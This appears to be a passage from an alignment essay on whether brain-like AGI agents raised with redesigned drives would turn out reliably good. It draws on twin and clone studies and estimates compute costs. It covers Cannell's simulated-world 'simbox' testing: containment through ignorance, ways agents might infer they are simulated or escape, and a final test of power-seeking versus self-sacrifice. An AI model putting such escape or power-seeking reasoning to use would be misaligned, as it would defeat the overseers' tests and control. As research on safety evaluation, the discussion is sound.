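|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a new seed | Same | Same | Same at the start |
| Cloned fish in separate tanks | Same | Same | Nearly the same |
| Identical mice in one enclosure | Same | Same | Same place, different experiences |
| Identical twins in one home | Same | Same | Similar |
| Identical twins in different homes | Same | Same | Different home, similar culture |
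| Rerun with corrected drives | Changed | Same | Same at the start |

None of the natural cases matches the remedy in the last row, which is retraining with changed drives. They can only indicate how much individuals vary when the drives stay the same.

### Cloned fish and identical mice

The Amazon molly is an all-female freshwater fish whose daughters are clones of their mother. The young need no parental care, so researchers can separate them at birth. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, expected clones raised alone in matching surroundings to behave alike. They put some mollies in separate compartments at birth and others after 7 or 28 days in groups of four. At seven weeks, they tested each of the 94 surviving fish four times, measuring how far it swam in an open arena in five minutes.

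Among the fish that had grown up alone, about 30% of the variation in distance was between individuals, and the rest was between trials of the same fish. Time spent with siblings made no significant difference. The clones varied about as much as the researchers had previously seen in a related species whose members are not clones.

To find out when such differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 clones every three seconds during the day for the first 70 days of their lives (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Neither body size nor which mother a fish came from explained these differences. Fish that swam faster on the first day still tended to be faster ten weeks later, and the differences between fish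 gradually widened.

The researchers suspect that the differences began before birth, perhaps through chance events in the embryo, although they can't rule out a cause in the hours before they moved the fish to their tanks. *Born This Way* describes a larger experiment with 107 clones, some raised with signs of predators around them. The differences again began before birth, and they persisted under stress.

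In Laskowski and colleagues' experiment on mollies, a fish's behaviour in its first three weeks predicted its behaviour several weeks later less well than its behaviour at older ages did. If brain-like agents developed the same way, developers could learn something about an agent from its first days, but they would have to wait to learn the rest.

Genetically identical mice can become different through what they do after birth. Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 such mice in one large enclosure for three months and tracked their movements. The mice became less and less alike in how widely they roamed. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, these differences explained 20% of the variation in the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory.

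Later experiments found similar divergence. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, 38 mice grew less alike over 12 weeks, as some continued to roam widely and others gradually roamed less. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* describes 18 identical mice that shared an environment called Souris City and developed stable individual profiles, although the researchers repeatedly changed the rules for getting a drink.

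A mouse that roams further meets different animals and objects, so it has different things to learn. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (2018), Körholz, Zocher and colleagues tested whether rich surroundings increase variation by comparing 40 genetically identical mice from an enriched enclosure with 40 from standard cages. Enrichment increased the variation between mice in some traits but not others. A richer simulated childhood might therefore make agents more capable but also make them differ more from one another.

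Mice that share an enclosure can't be treated as independent runs, and neither can agents that grow up in a group. Some variation that looks random may also come from upbringing. In *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, differences in how genetically alike mice cared for their pups correlated with differences in the pups' behaviour.

### A difference in wiring that predicts behaviour

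Genetically identical fruit flies also differ. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* mentions differences in how they turn, fold their wings, respond to light and walk towards objects. Linneweber and colleagues (2020) traced the last of these differences to the brain. They watched flies walk back and forth between two unreachable dark stripes. Some took a nearly straight path, while others wandered.

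The researchers then examined a group of neurons in each fly's visual system. Flies whose wiring differed more between the left and right sides of the brain tended to walk straighter. This asymmetry arises by chance as the brain develops, and flies do not pass it on to their offspring.

The asymmetry resembles an artificial agent's random starting weights. Developers could inspect those weights before training began, but they would need to know which ones mattered. A brain-like agent's learning subsystem would also start with no useful content, whereas an insect's visual system has much inborn structure.

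The animal experiments mostly measured movement, which is a poor measure of values. A fast fish and a slow one may want exactly the same things. Roaming is somewhat more relevant, since it could reflect a taste for novelty, but it is still weak evidence of whether an animal cares what happens to others. Researchers studying humans can ask about attitudes and record crimes, but they have much less control over upbringing.

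### Heritability, and what the numbers leave out

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences. Researchers divide the rest into the shared environment, which makes siblings from the same home more alike, and the non-shared environment, which makes them different and includes luck.

Identical twins have nearly all their genes in common. Fraternal twins have on average about half of the genetic variation in common, like other siblings. In the simplest model, which Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability*, explains for beginners, the three shares are A for genes, C for the shared environment and E for the non-shared environment. They add up to 1. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

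r₁ = A + C

r₂ = A/2 + C

Solving these equations gives A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁ and E = 1 − r₁. Suppose identical twins' scores on an honesty questionnaire correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25. Then A = 0.50, C = 0 and E = 0.50.

Measurement error inflates E, the non-shared share of variation, because it makes twins' scores differ even if the twins do not. If a fifth of the variation in the questionnaire's scores is error, only 0.30 of the measured 0.50 is real difference between twins. The real variation totals 0.80, so the true non-shared share is 0.30/0.80 = 37.5%. Ignoring the error would exaggerate how much a repeated childhood changes people.

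Correcting for it still leaves large differences. If r is the true correlation, the typical difference between identical twins is √(1 − r) times the typical difference between two random people. In this example r is 0.625, so twins typically differ 61% as much as strangers do. Reruns can therefore vary a good deal even when the correlation sounds high.

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences between people, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of how strongly genes cause the trait. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer corrects this mistake in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?* (2024). People have two arms because of their genes, but as Byrnes points out, the number of arms has low heritability because most of the variation comes from accidents. Similarly, a drive that everybody had at the same strength would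 contribute nothing to heritability, however much it influenced them, so twin studies can't detect the most universal human drives.

The simple model also assumes that each gene has a separate effect, but Byrnes thinks that combinations of genes matter a great deal for personality and mental health. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share only about a quarter of two-gene combinations. If combinations matter, the model therefore overestimates A and underestimates C. If the genes behind drives interact like this, the effect of strengthening one of the agent's drives could depend heavily on the others.

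### What twins have in common as adults

Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined 50 years of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, many of whom appeared in several studies. Average heritability was 49%, and the shared environment accounted for 17% of the variation. For adult traits in developed countries, Byrnes attributes about half of the variation to genes and close to none to the shared environment. Polderman's average covers medical as well as psychological traits and people of all ages, and the childhood home usually influences children more than adults.

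In Minnesota, Bouchard and colleagues (1990) studied twins who had grown up apart. On many measures of personality, interests and social attitudes, the identical twins were about as similar as identical twins who had grown up together. But adoption agencies don't choose families at random, and few of the twins' homes would have differed as much as a hospital and a simulated village.

Some social attitudes depend more on upbringing than others do. Byrnes cites a 2012 study by Hatemi and McDermott in which the shared environment strongly affected which political party people identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were. In 1990, Eaves and colleagues found a similarly strong effect on religious affiliation. Byrnes suggests that many people keep the party or religion they grew up with and find a place within it that suits their temperament. Two hospital agents might likewise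 learn different rules for whom to serve first but be equally willing to bend them.

Antisocial behaviour is closer than party membership to what developers would worry about. Rhee and Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies of it and attributed 41% of the variation to genes, 16% to the shared environment and 43% to the non-shared environment. The 43% includes measurement error, but it suggests that two people with the same genes and the same home could still differ considerably in how they treat others.

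### The case that human drives are reliable

Byrnes thinks these findings support his view that continual learning gradually replaces childhood habits with ones that suit a person's innate rewards. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he adds that moving house, changing jobs and falling in love help by exposing people to alternatives.

Parents also have much less control over a child's rewards than the child's own brain does. If a child finds defiant thoughts rewarding, the brain delivers that reward at exactly the right moment, perhaps 3,000 times a day in Byrnes's illustration. Parents give praise only a few times a day, they may reward a lie they didn't notice, and the child may not even enjoy the praise.

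This account also explains why many traits become more heritable as people grow up. Byrnes, in a reply to the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values*, imagines a woman, Alice, whose innate rewards predispose her to authoritarian ideas. If she never hears those ideas as a child, she won't be authoritarian then. By adulthood she will probably have come across them, and she will find them appealing, so her drives will have taken decades to produce the value.

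Miller's essay criticised shard theory, which the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced it as a perspective that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. For example, a child who has enjoyed playing with friends might develop a shard that favours seeing them again. According to the theory, fairly simple reward circuitry and ordinary experience produce complicated adult values.

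Turner and Pope take humans as evidence that rewards and experiences can reliably produce values. Although people grow up in very different places and no gene describes their friends or families, most come to care about both. If shard theory is right, developers might not need to write out every value they want an agent to have. They could look for rewards and experiences that lead to those values.

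Miller objected that the theory treats people too much like blank slates, since genetic differences explain much of the variation in their values. Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half of that variation, and that his theory is mainly about how genes influence values. Byrnes agrees that learned desires far outnumber innate rewards, but he objects to calling the reward circuitry crude. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

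### The case that the remaining differences matter

The same evidence can be worrying. If identical twins from one home can turn out differently, human drives make certain values common but don't fix a person's values. Developers who only wanted an agent somewhere in the ordinary human range might accept that, but that range includes people who steal, bully or commit murder. An agent that could copy itself or break into computer systems would also have far more opportunity than most people to act on a bad value.

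Developers also can't simply find the childhood event that made the difference and remove it. Byrnes describes a 2000 review by Turkheimer and Waldron that looked at birth order, friends, teachers and how differently parents treated their children. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of any of these on adult outcomes from zero. Turkheimer calls this the "gloomy prospect". Byrnes suggests that much of E, the variation not explained by genes or shared upbringing, is measurement error, biological noise and luck, such as meeting the friend who introduces someone to a future spouse.

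Lifelong learning won't erase the effects of every accident. Byrnes gives regional accents and some childhood phobias as exceptions, and he thinks people can miss things that would have suited them, as when someone who would love needlework never tries it. By contrast, he thinks almost everyone tries dishonesty at some point, then keeps or abandons it according to how rewarding it feels. If he is right, chance should matter more for obscure interests than for basic ways of treating people. This is less certain because twin studies attribute much of the variation in antisocial behaviour to non-shared environment, though measurement error and changing circumstances may account for some of it.

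A reader of Byrnes's 2023 post suggested a further difficulty: even if a person could in principle get from any set of habits to any other, doing so might take longer than a lifetime. An agent that thinks faster than people might have time to explore more.

### Childhoods outside the usual range

Adoption studies mostly compare ordinary homes. If almost every child in a study has enough food and someone to talk to, the study can't measure how much those things matter. Byrnes therefore claims that parenting has little effect on adult personality only for reasonably common middle-class childhoods. He excludes extreme neglect and poverty, and notes that children adopted from very poor countries into rich ones score higher on intelligence tests as adults.

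The clearest evidence comes from children who spent their early years in severely deprived Romanian orphanages. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed 165 of these children after British families adopted them. Those who had spent more than six months in an institution were more likely to be inattentive, have autism-like symptoms and be overfamiliar with strangers, even as young adults. Those who had left sooner did about as well as 52 children adopted within Britain.

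Later experience repaired some of the damage. The children who had stayed longest were more likely to have low intelligence scores when young, but had largely caught up by early adulthood. About a fifth of them had none of the main problems at any assessment. The same deprivation evidently affected children differently, and learning in a good home reversed some of its effects more fully than others.

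Children who leave orphanages early might differ from the rest in other ways. To address this, researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned 136 institutionalised children to foster care or to the usual care, which generally meant staying in an institution. The foster children later scored higher on intelligence tests, particularly if they had moved early. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence that the upbringing caused the difference.

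The orphans were presumably born with ordinary human drives, but those drives needed people to respond to. We can't tell from good results in ordinary families how strange an upbringing can be before good drives fail in this way.

### Drives that no animal has had

Twins and clones vary only slightly around drives that evolution has already tested. People may differ in how much they enjoy approval, but nobody has an innate drive to increase a company's bank balance. Selective breeding can change drives a little more. Pope points out that breeders couldn't have produced tame foxes unless the animals already differed in their innate reward circuitry. But the breeders worked with drives that foxes already had, whereas programmers could write entirely new ones.

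The 50% figure for human heritability also wouldn't carry over to such agents. Suppose genes and everything else each contribute 0.5 to the variance in a human trait. If developers tried sets of drives whose effects were three times as spread out, the drives would contribute nine times as much variance, or 4.5. That would be 90% of the new total of 5, even though chance and upbringing had the same effect as before. A high percentage would show only that the drives differed a lot. Agents raised with any one set could still vary as much as human twins do, and all of them could have values no human has ever had.

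## Building a simulated upbringing

An agent with good innate drives could still turn out badly if its simulated world gave those drives too little to respond to, as happened to children in Romanian orphanages. Developers might then blame the drives and discard the best set they had. They need a simulation that is good enough for an agent to grow up in before they can judge any drives.

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* contains the most detailed plan for such a simulated world. Cannell treats writing that world as a large part of the difficulty.

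### A world without computers

In Cannell's plan, agents are born in the simulation and generally die there. Information flows almost entirely outwards, to the developers. They might take only a score from an unpromising agent, but might eventually take a very promising agent itself out of the simulation.

Cannell relies on the agents' ignorance to keep them inside the simulation. Their world has no advanced technology, and they have no words for computation or simulation. Their senses are also suited to the simulated world. He argues that an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we have to accept a world with four spatial dimensions.

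Cannell doesn't expect a clever agent to work out that it lives in a simulation. He says that if Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, but would more likely have been a farmer. A mind with enormous computing power could perhaps infer roughly what the outside world is like from one short life, but Cannell thinks this would take about as much computation as a whole civilisation, and that developers would notice.

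Developers also want to know how inventive a design is, but a village offers little to invent, so Cannell proposes adding magic. A system of spells can be a hard intellectual puzzle that agents have practical reasons to solve. It can also compress centuries of technology, with one spell standing in for nuclear weapons and another, which raises the dead, for uploading human minds to computers.

The hospital agent might grow up in a walled town, where it fetches bandages for a healer and learns a charm that doubles whatever is on a shelf. Using the charm would have to leave other people with less. Otherwise, an agent with drives A could fill its shelves without depriving anyone, and the developers would never see the fault.

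Cannell would start with a much simpler simulation, a text adventure in which a language model describes the world and the agents type their actions. Later worlds might resemble the building game Minecraft, and eventually the film *The Matrix* in a fantasy setting. People would write the worlds with help from language models, and the simulation engine would fill in the landscapes and minor characters.

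### A world without divine judgement

An agent that believes its life is a test, with paradise for those who pass, has a selfish reason to be kind. Cannell considers this a bigger problem than escape. Developers could inspect the agent's mind to find out why it was kind, but he thinks doing so for every important decision might cost too much. He would rather design worlds whose religions don't judge people on how they treat others.

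He admits that human societies have often come to believe in an afterlife with some kind of judgement, but he takes encouragement from Confucianism, which pays little attention to an afterlife. Beliefs about judgement would also do less harm if the judgement didn't depend on kindness. In Aztec religion, as he describes it, people who drowned or were killed by lightning went to a special paradise. An agent that believed this might go out in thunderstorms, but it would have no extra reason to share its bandages.

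The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *Blog post review* (2022), thinks this worry shows that Cannell expects AIs to resemble humans too closely. He also doubts that developers could afford to simulate a population large enough for such religions to develop. But an agent with a strong Approval Reward might imagine an audience without any religion, as the joiner does when she recuts a hidden joint. Wanting that audience's approval is a less misleading motive than hope of paradise, because it comes from the agent's drives and would probably last after release.

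### The judges and the final choice

The writers would stage dilemmas to give Cannell's panels of judges something to score. In the walled town, for example, a flood might ruin a rival healer's stock when the agent's own shelves are full.

The judges could also search an agent's past and present thoughts, including its inner speech. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes calls this a fine idea but expects it to miss things. His own inner speech is full of made-up terms that only he understands, and he uses the same words for very different thoughts. McCluskey suspects that making an agent's inner speech readable would take significant effort.

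The most promising agents would face a final test, in which one of them acquires enough magic to defeat everybody else. In Cannell's example, the winner then has two options:

- It can bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, but must die to do so.
- It can keep permanent power over the world, but all the others are lost for good.

Cannell chose this scene because it resembles the real decision he worries about, in which an AGI might have to choose between its own power and ours. McCluskey had assumed that a simbox would show whether an agent helps others or sets out to conquer the world. Cannell replied that a fully altruistic agent might conquer the world to stop a selfish one from doing it, and that the real test is what the agent does afterwards.

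Cannell also proposes letting the defeated agents judge the winners. Developers would run several worlds in parallel, copy the defeated agents out of them, and let each one choose which winner's world to live in. He compares this to an economic method that measures how much a person's decision helps or harms everyone else. The agents' choices would be informative only if the worlds had started out alike. Otherwise, a selfish winner might be popular because its world had better harvests.

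Cannell wants to test designs more than individual agents. If agents with one set of drives kept doing well, the developers would raise a new agent with those drives outside the simbox. A later section covers how far they could trust the result.

### What the drives need from the world

A drive to help people can work only if it becomes connected to the agent's learned idea of a person, which the steering subsystem can't read directly. Cannell thinks that evolution solved this problem with what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching, which works in three steps:

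1. An innate circuit detects a crude version of something important. Human babies have a face detector that Cannell compares to a smiley. Byrnes describes it as a detector of three dark blobs in a rough triangle.
2. The learning subsystem gradually forms a much better concept of a face, and this concept tends to become active at the same moments as the crude detector.
3. The steering subsystem uses that correlation to find the learned concept and connect it to the drive. From then on, the drive benefits from everything the agent learns about faces.

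The crude detector can be inaccurate as long as faces match it better than anything else the young agent sees. Whether they do depends on what else is in the agent's world.

Suppose the detector fires 1,000 times during the weeks when the connection forms. In an ordinary home, faces might set it off 900 times and other objects 100 times, so the drive connects to faces. If the people in the walled town wear deep hoods and every door has two iron studs above a keyhole, doors might instead set it off 900 times and faces 100 times. The agent would then grow up fond of doors and indifferent to people, even though the same drives would have worked in an ordinary home.

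If developers ran the outer-loop search entirely in that town, they would reject those drives whichever seeds they used. They would have to test the drives in a second world with different doors to find out that the upbringing was at fault.

Cannell sees the same kind of failure in imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched gosling learns whom to follow. If the first large moving thing it sees is a person, it may follow the person. He also notes that people raised together as children seldom feel sexually attracted to each other, but close relatives raised apart sometimes do, because their innate circuits never marked them as family.

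He believes these connections must form during a critical period, so adding companions later may not repair the damage. The table gives examples of what a simulated childhood would need. The first three signals come from Cannell's account of human instincts, and the poor outcomes are hypothetical.

| Innate signal | What the world must contain | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crude face detector | Faces that fit the pattern better than other common objects do | The agent becomes attached to doors or masks |
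| Detectors for expressions, pupil size and tone of voice | Companions whose faces and voices change with their feelings | The agent doesn't notice suffering |
| Fear of loud noises and large, fast movements | Dangers that come with noise and movement | The agent fears festivals but not floods |
| Reward when somebody gets what they asked for | People whose requests usually reflect their needs | The agent fills orders and ignores patients who can't speak |
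| A drive to protect the helpless | A younger companion who depends on the agent for a long time | The drive never connects to anyone |

Companions also have to arrive at the right time, because Cannell's agents are meant to change from selfish to altruistic as they grow up. An agent that changes too early may learn less or misunderstand the people it's trying to help, while one that changes too late could become powerful while it's still selfish.

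Another uncertainty is how many human drives need something to respond to. Byrnes expects human social instincts to consist of about thirty separate innate reactions, and guesses that Cannell expects about five. If Byrnes is right, a simulated childhood could lack many more of the things these reactions respond to, and nobody yet knows what most of those things are.

Cannell suggests a shortcut that evolution never had. Developers could train some early agents in a suitable world, find the circuits that came to represent what other agents want, and build those circuits into the next agents as innate detectors. These would be far better than a detector that responds to three dark blobs. But any distortion from the first agents' childhoods would carry over, so the developers would have to be confident about at least one upbringing. Byrnes thinks the idea is perfectly good but might not work.

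### Realism and containment

If the town's inhabitants have cartoon faces, the developers must write detectors for cartoon faces. They will have to rewrite those detectors for real faces before they raise an agent in the real world, so the drives they release will differ slightly from the ones they tested. A more realistic simulation avoids this problem but gives the agents more clues about the real world.

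McCluskey calls the trade-off between realism and containment his main concern. He is fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen when they balanced it against other goals. He thinks that a small village would probably reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that developers would need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders.

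McCluskey worries that an agent in a simulated world with few resources would be less ambitious than it would be in ours. In a simulated world that seemed to have plenty, it might try to build a planet-sized computer. The attempt would fail because the simulation couldn't supply the computing power, and the agent might infer that its world was artificial.

In reply, Cannell explained that minds in his worlds would be separate from matter, and the simulated physics wouldn't support computers at all. He also argued that a world can look vast without needing much more computing power, since video games already generate huge landscapes and large numbers of minor characters. The engine only has to work out what the agents can observe. McCluskey was still sceptical about the amount of computation needed to simulate enough agents.

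Convincing companions may be harder to provide than simulated land. A reader of *Blog post review* objected that the companions must be intelligent and humanlike for the test to be useful, and that nobody would have such minds without uploading people. Cannell's plan partly avoids this by raising the agents together as one another's companions. But if their drives are bad, each agent also grows up among companions with bad drives. An agent with good drives raised among them might learn to distrust everyone, and the developers would again blame the wrong thing.

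People could also enter the simulation. Cannell thinks some careful human participation may be necessary to start the first generation, though players have motives of their own. Byrnes has suggested using trained actors who would know not to reveal that the world is simulated. An actor could still slip and mention something that doesn't exist in that world, such as a telephone, which could spoil the experiment for every agent that heard it.

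How realistic the simulation must be also depends on what developers do with a successful agent. Among the options Byrnes has described, they could switch it off and use the same design to raise a new agent in the real world, or they could show the existing agent a way out of the simulation and hope that it stays kind. Realism may be especially important if they let the existing agent out, because its beliefs and preferences need to carry over. A simpler simulation might be enough if they retrain from scratch, provided that the drives respond to the same things in the simulation and in reality.

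### Learning without the modern world

Keeping agents ignorant also means withholding most of the material that today's AI systems learn from. In an exchange with Cannell, one reader pointed out that developers couldn't give the agents the internet, because it describes computers, machine learning and simulations. Developers would have to replace it with material from inside the simulation, which the reader thought could take as much computation as simulating a civilisation.

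Cannell disagreed, and expects an agent to need the equivalent of about twenty years of experience, whether it grows up in a simbox or with access to the internet. Writers could give the simulated world its own books and history. They could also draw on real human knowledge, as long as they removed anything modern or out of place.

The disagreement depends on how efficiently the agent learns. Cannell roughly equates a year of human experience with 0.1 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, so twenty years would be about 2 billion. He puts the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at 500 billion tokens, or 250 times as much. Cannell's estimate is reasonable if a brain-like agent learns as efficiently as a child, but if it needs as much text as GPT-3, writing a private library for it would be a huge task.

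The reader suggested building one master world and using it for many designs. The world would then have to be built only once, and the designs would be easier to compare because they would all learn from the same material. But an accidental feature of that world, such as the studded doors, would affect every result.

An agent that grew up without electricity also can't run a modern hospital's store. The developers must either teach it about the modern world or raise another agent with the same drives in that world. Byrnes considers the step of learning about computation "fraught with danger". The same drives might produce a kind agent in the simbox and a dangerous one outside.

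Cannell answers that people born in 2000 AD are not noticeably less altruistic than people born in 0 AD, and that any useful method should cope with such a mild change. But learning about computers didn't give people the power to copy or rewrite themselves, whereas a brain-like agent would discover both possibilities at once. Cannell's suggestion of including magical counterparts of modern ideas could help. For example, a spell that copies the caster would let developers see how an agent behaves when there are two of it.

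An agent making itself more intelligent is harder to represent with magic. The reader imagined a potion that makes an agent twice as clever and asked how developers could simulate its effect. Cannell replied that they could upgrade the agent's software when it drank the potion. But developers could only use improvements they already knew about, so they wouldn't see what the agent might become by inventing its own.

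### Fast childhoods and slow people

Byrnes expects brain-like agents to learn much faster than people. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised 2026), he gives the example of an agent that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and could get twenty years of experience in about a week.

People can't speed up to match the simulation. If the upbringing included 2,000 hours of conversation with a person, those hours alone would take 83 days. Ten copies of the agent could talk to ten people at once and combine what they learned, which would cut the time to just over eight days. Byrnes thinks the combined agent might learn almost as much as it would from having the same conversations one after another, especially if they covered different topics. Even so, the conversations would take longer than the rest of the childhood. A team that insisted on them could fall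 behind competitors who had decided, rightly or wrongly, that human contact was unnecessary.

He therefore suggests the agent could learn mostly by watching videos of people, since developers can speed up the playback. He thinks modern Western cultures overestimate how much children need explicit teaching, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found such teaching to be rare in most societies. Developers could also label the people in the videos so that the agent would admire and imitate the right ones.

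Ordinary videos often show cars and telephones, so a simbox would need specially made ones. Videos also can't respond to the agent. Nobody on the screen will frown if it drops a tray of bandages or thank it for picking them up, so Approval Reward would have little to respond to. Byrnes doesn't think developers could leave out interaction entirely, but he hopes it could be a small part of the upbringing.

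In a 2017 paper, Jilk and colleagues proposed working out the human social instincts, installing them in an agent and then raising the agent in a loving human family. Byrnes thinks this kind of upbringing would probably work but doubts that it is necessary or practical.

Cannell would speed up childhood differently, by having copies of an agent share most of what they learn. A hundred copies could live in a hundred separate worlds, and each would seem to learn almost a hundred times faster than its own experience could explain. Memories from the other worlds might appear as dreams. He warns that too much sharing would produce something like a hive mind and leave many possible kinds of mind unexplored. It would also give developers less evidence about the drives, because the copies wouldn't be independent runs.

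### What developers could build now

Researchers can already test agents in small simulated societies. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, is a collection of simple multiplayer games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest. It tests whether trained agents can get along with partners they have never met. It is useful for comparing simple cooperative drives, but its players are small figures on a grid that have no facial expressions and don't grow up with companions they could later remember.

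Learned world models can produce much richer scenery. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it. According to the company, the worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, and the system's memory of what it has shown lasts about one minute. That is too short for a simulated upbringing, because a child needs the same mother to come back the next morning. The company also said modelling several independent agents in one world was still a research problem.

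Early simboxes would probably use a conventional game engine for lasting facts and a learned model for details, because an engine can store a house or a person indefinitely, as Minecraft does with its worlds. Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of human play and practised inside that model until it could obtain diamonds in the real game. Its model covered only about ten seconds of past events at a time, which is long enough to practise digging but much too short to learn whom to trust.

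SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind also announced in 2025, can follow instructions and hold conversations in many three-dimensional games, so it would make a lively companion. But it is built on the company's Gemini language model, which has learned from a vast amount of modern text, so it is not ignorant in the way Cannell's plan requires. Its developers also acknowledged that it had only a short memory of its interactions.

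Language models could also play the villagers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google used one to run 25 characters in a simulated town who remembered earlier events, formed relationships and spread news of a party. Using such characters would partly address the objection that companions would have to be uploaded people. But their speech would need strict filtering to keep out mentions of the modern world, and they imitate feelings without necessarily having them. After years with them, an agent might learn that nothing it did to them really mattered.

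## What repeated artificial childhoods would cost

After building a simulated world, developers would still have to pay to raise agents in it. They would have to raise many, because they would learn little about a set of drives from just one. Nobody has built a brain-like agent, so the actual price of an artificial childhood is unknown, but we can roughly estimate it from researchers' estimates of how much computing a human brain does.

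### The price of one training run

Engineers usually measure computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. If an agent learned as efficiently as a person, raising it would take about as many operations as a brain performs on the way to adulthood. The price in dollars would be

cost = (brain operations per second × seconds of life ÷ chip operations per second) ÷ 3,600 × price per chip-hour

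The brackets give the number of seconds a single chip would need, and dividing by 3,600 turns those into hours.

The brain's computing speed is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating it. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He considered estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. He warned that the science is very far from settled.

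Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a childhood run at 10^15 operations per second takes about 9.5 × 10^23 operations. When Carlsmith was writing, a leading chip cost around $10,000 and could do about 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15, and large training runs typically achieve about 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, one dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations, and the childhood costs about $1.3 million.

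Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the H100, but they also cost more to rent. A chip that was twice as fast at twice the price would leave the bill unchanged. As the table shows, uncertainty about the brain affects the cost estimate far more than uncertainty about chips.

| Brain operations per second | Operations in 30 years | One run | 750 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | $13,000 | $10 million |
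| 10^15 | 10^24 | $1.3 million | $1 billion |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | $130 million | $100 billion |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | $1.3 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

The last column is for a programme that tries ten sets of drives and raises 75 agents with each, enough to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 5%.

The formula assumes that training an agent takes no more computation than running it for thirty years. The equivalent assumption would be badly wrong for most current systems. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train. A brain learns while it works, so thirty years of running it includes thirty years of training. An artificial version would need as little computation only if it also learned as much from each year as a person does.

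### Why the estimates differ so much

Byrnes is among the optimists about hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming graphics card of that year could run an AGI after people had spent a few years making its algorithm more efficient. He called 10^14 operations per second a very conservative upper bound on what this would take, which would put a thirty-year childhood at about $130,000. The first brain-like agents, whose drives would most need correcting, would not have had those years of improvement, so their childhoods could cost more.

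At the other extreme, Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated that running the algorithms of a human brain would take 10^21 operations per second, which he concluded would remain out of reach for the rest of the century. Byrnes replied in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* that the cost is still an open question. If Dettmers is right, retraining an agent from scratch even once would cost more than a trillion dollars, so nobody would do it.

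Cannell assumes 10^16 operations per second and estimates that a thirty-year run would cost less than $10 million, which he calls "nearly nothing". His main concern is memory. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* points out that a graphics chip of 2022 could do about a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. Such a chip is efficient only if it uses each piece of data many times, which a brain seldom does. A reader raised the same objection to Byrnes's post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, saying that a gaming card reaches its advertised speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers.

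Cannell estimates that a brain-sized agent's connections would fill about 10 terabytes, and its momentary activity another 10 to 100 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the connections alone would fill 125 chips. One agent running on those chips at human speed would use about 2% of their practical computing capacity at the middle estimate, and its childhood would take thirty years and cost $66 million.

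Suppose that a hundred copies of the agent live different parts of that childhood at once and pool what they learn. The copies can share one set of stored connections, so 250 chips can hold those connections and 100 gigabytes of activity for each copy. Together the copies gain thirty years of experience in about 110 days, and the bill falls back to $1.3 million. The low prices in the table therefore depend on merging the experience of many copies into one agent. Cannell and Byrnes expect this to work, but nobody has done it with a brain-like agent.

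A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who drew on Carlsmith's work, gives a much higher estimate. She considered several ways to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. One of them, the lifetime anchor, assumes that the system learns about as efficiently as a human does from birth to age 32. According to the research institute Epoch AI's summary of her 2020 draft, the raw figure for this anchor was about 10^27 operations, a thousand times what Carlsmith's middle estimate would give for the same 32 years.

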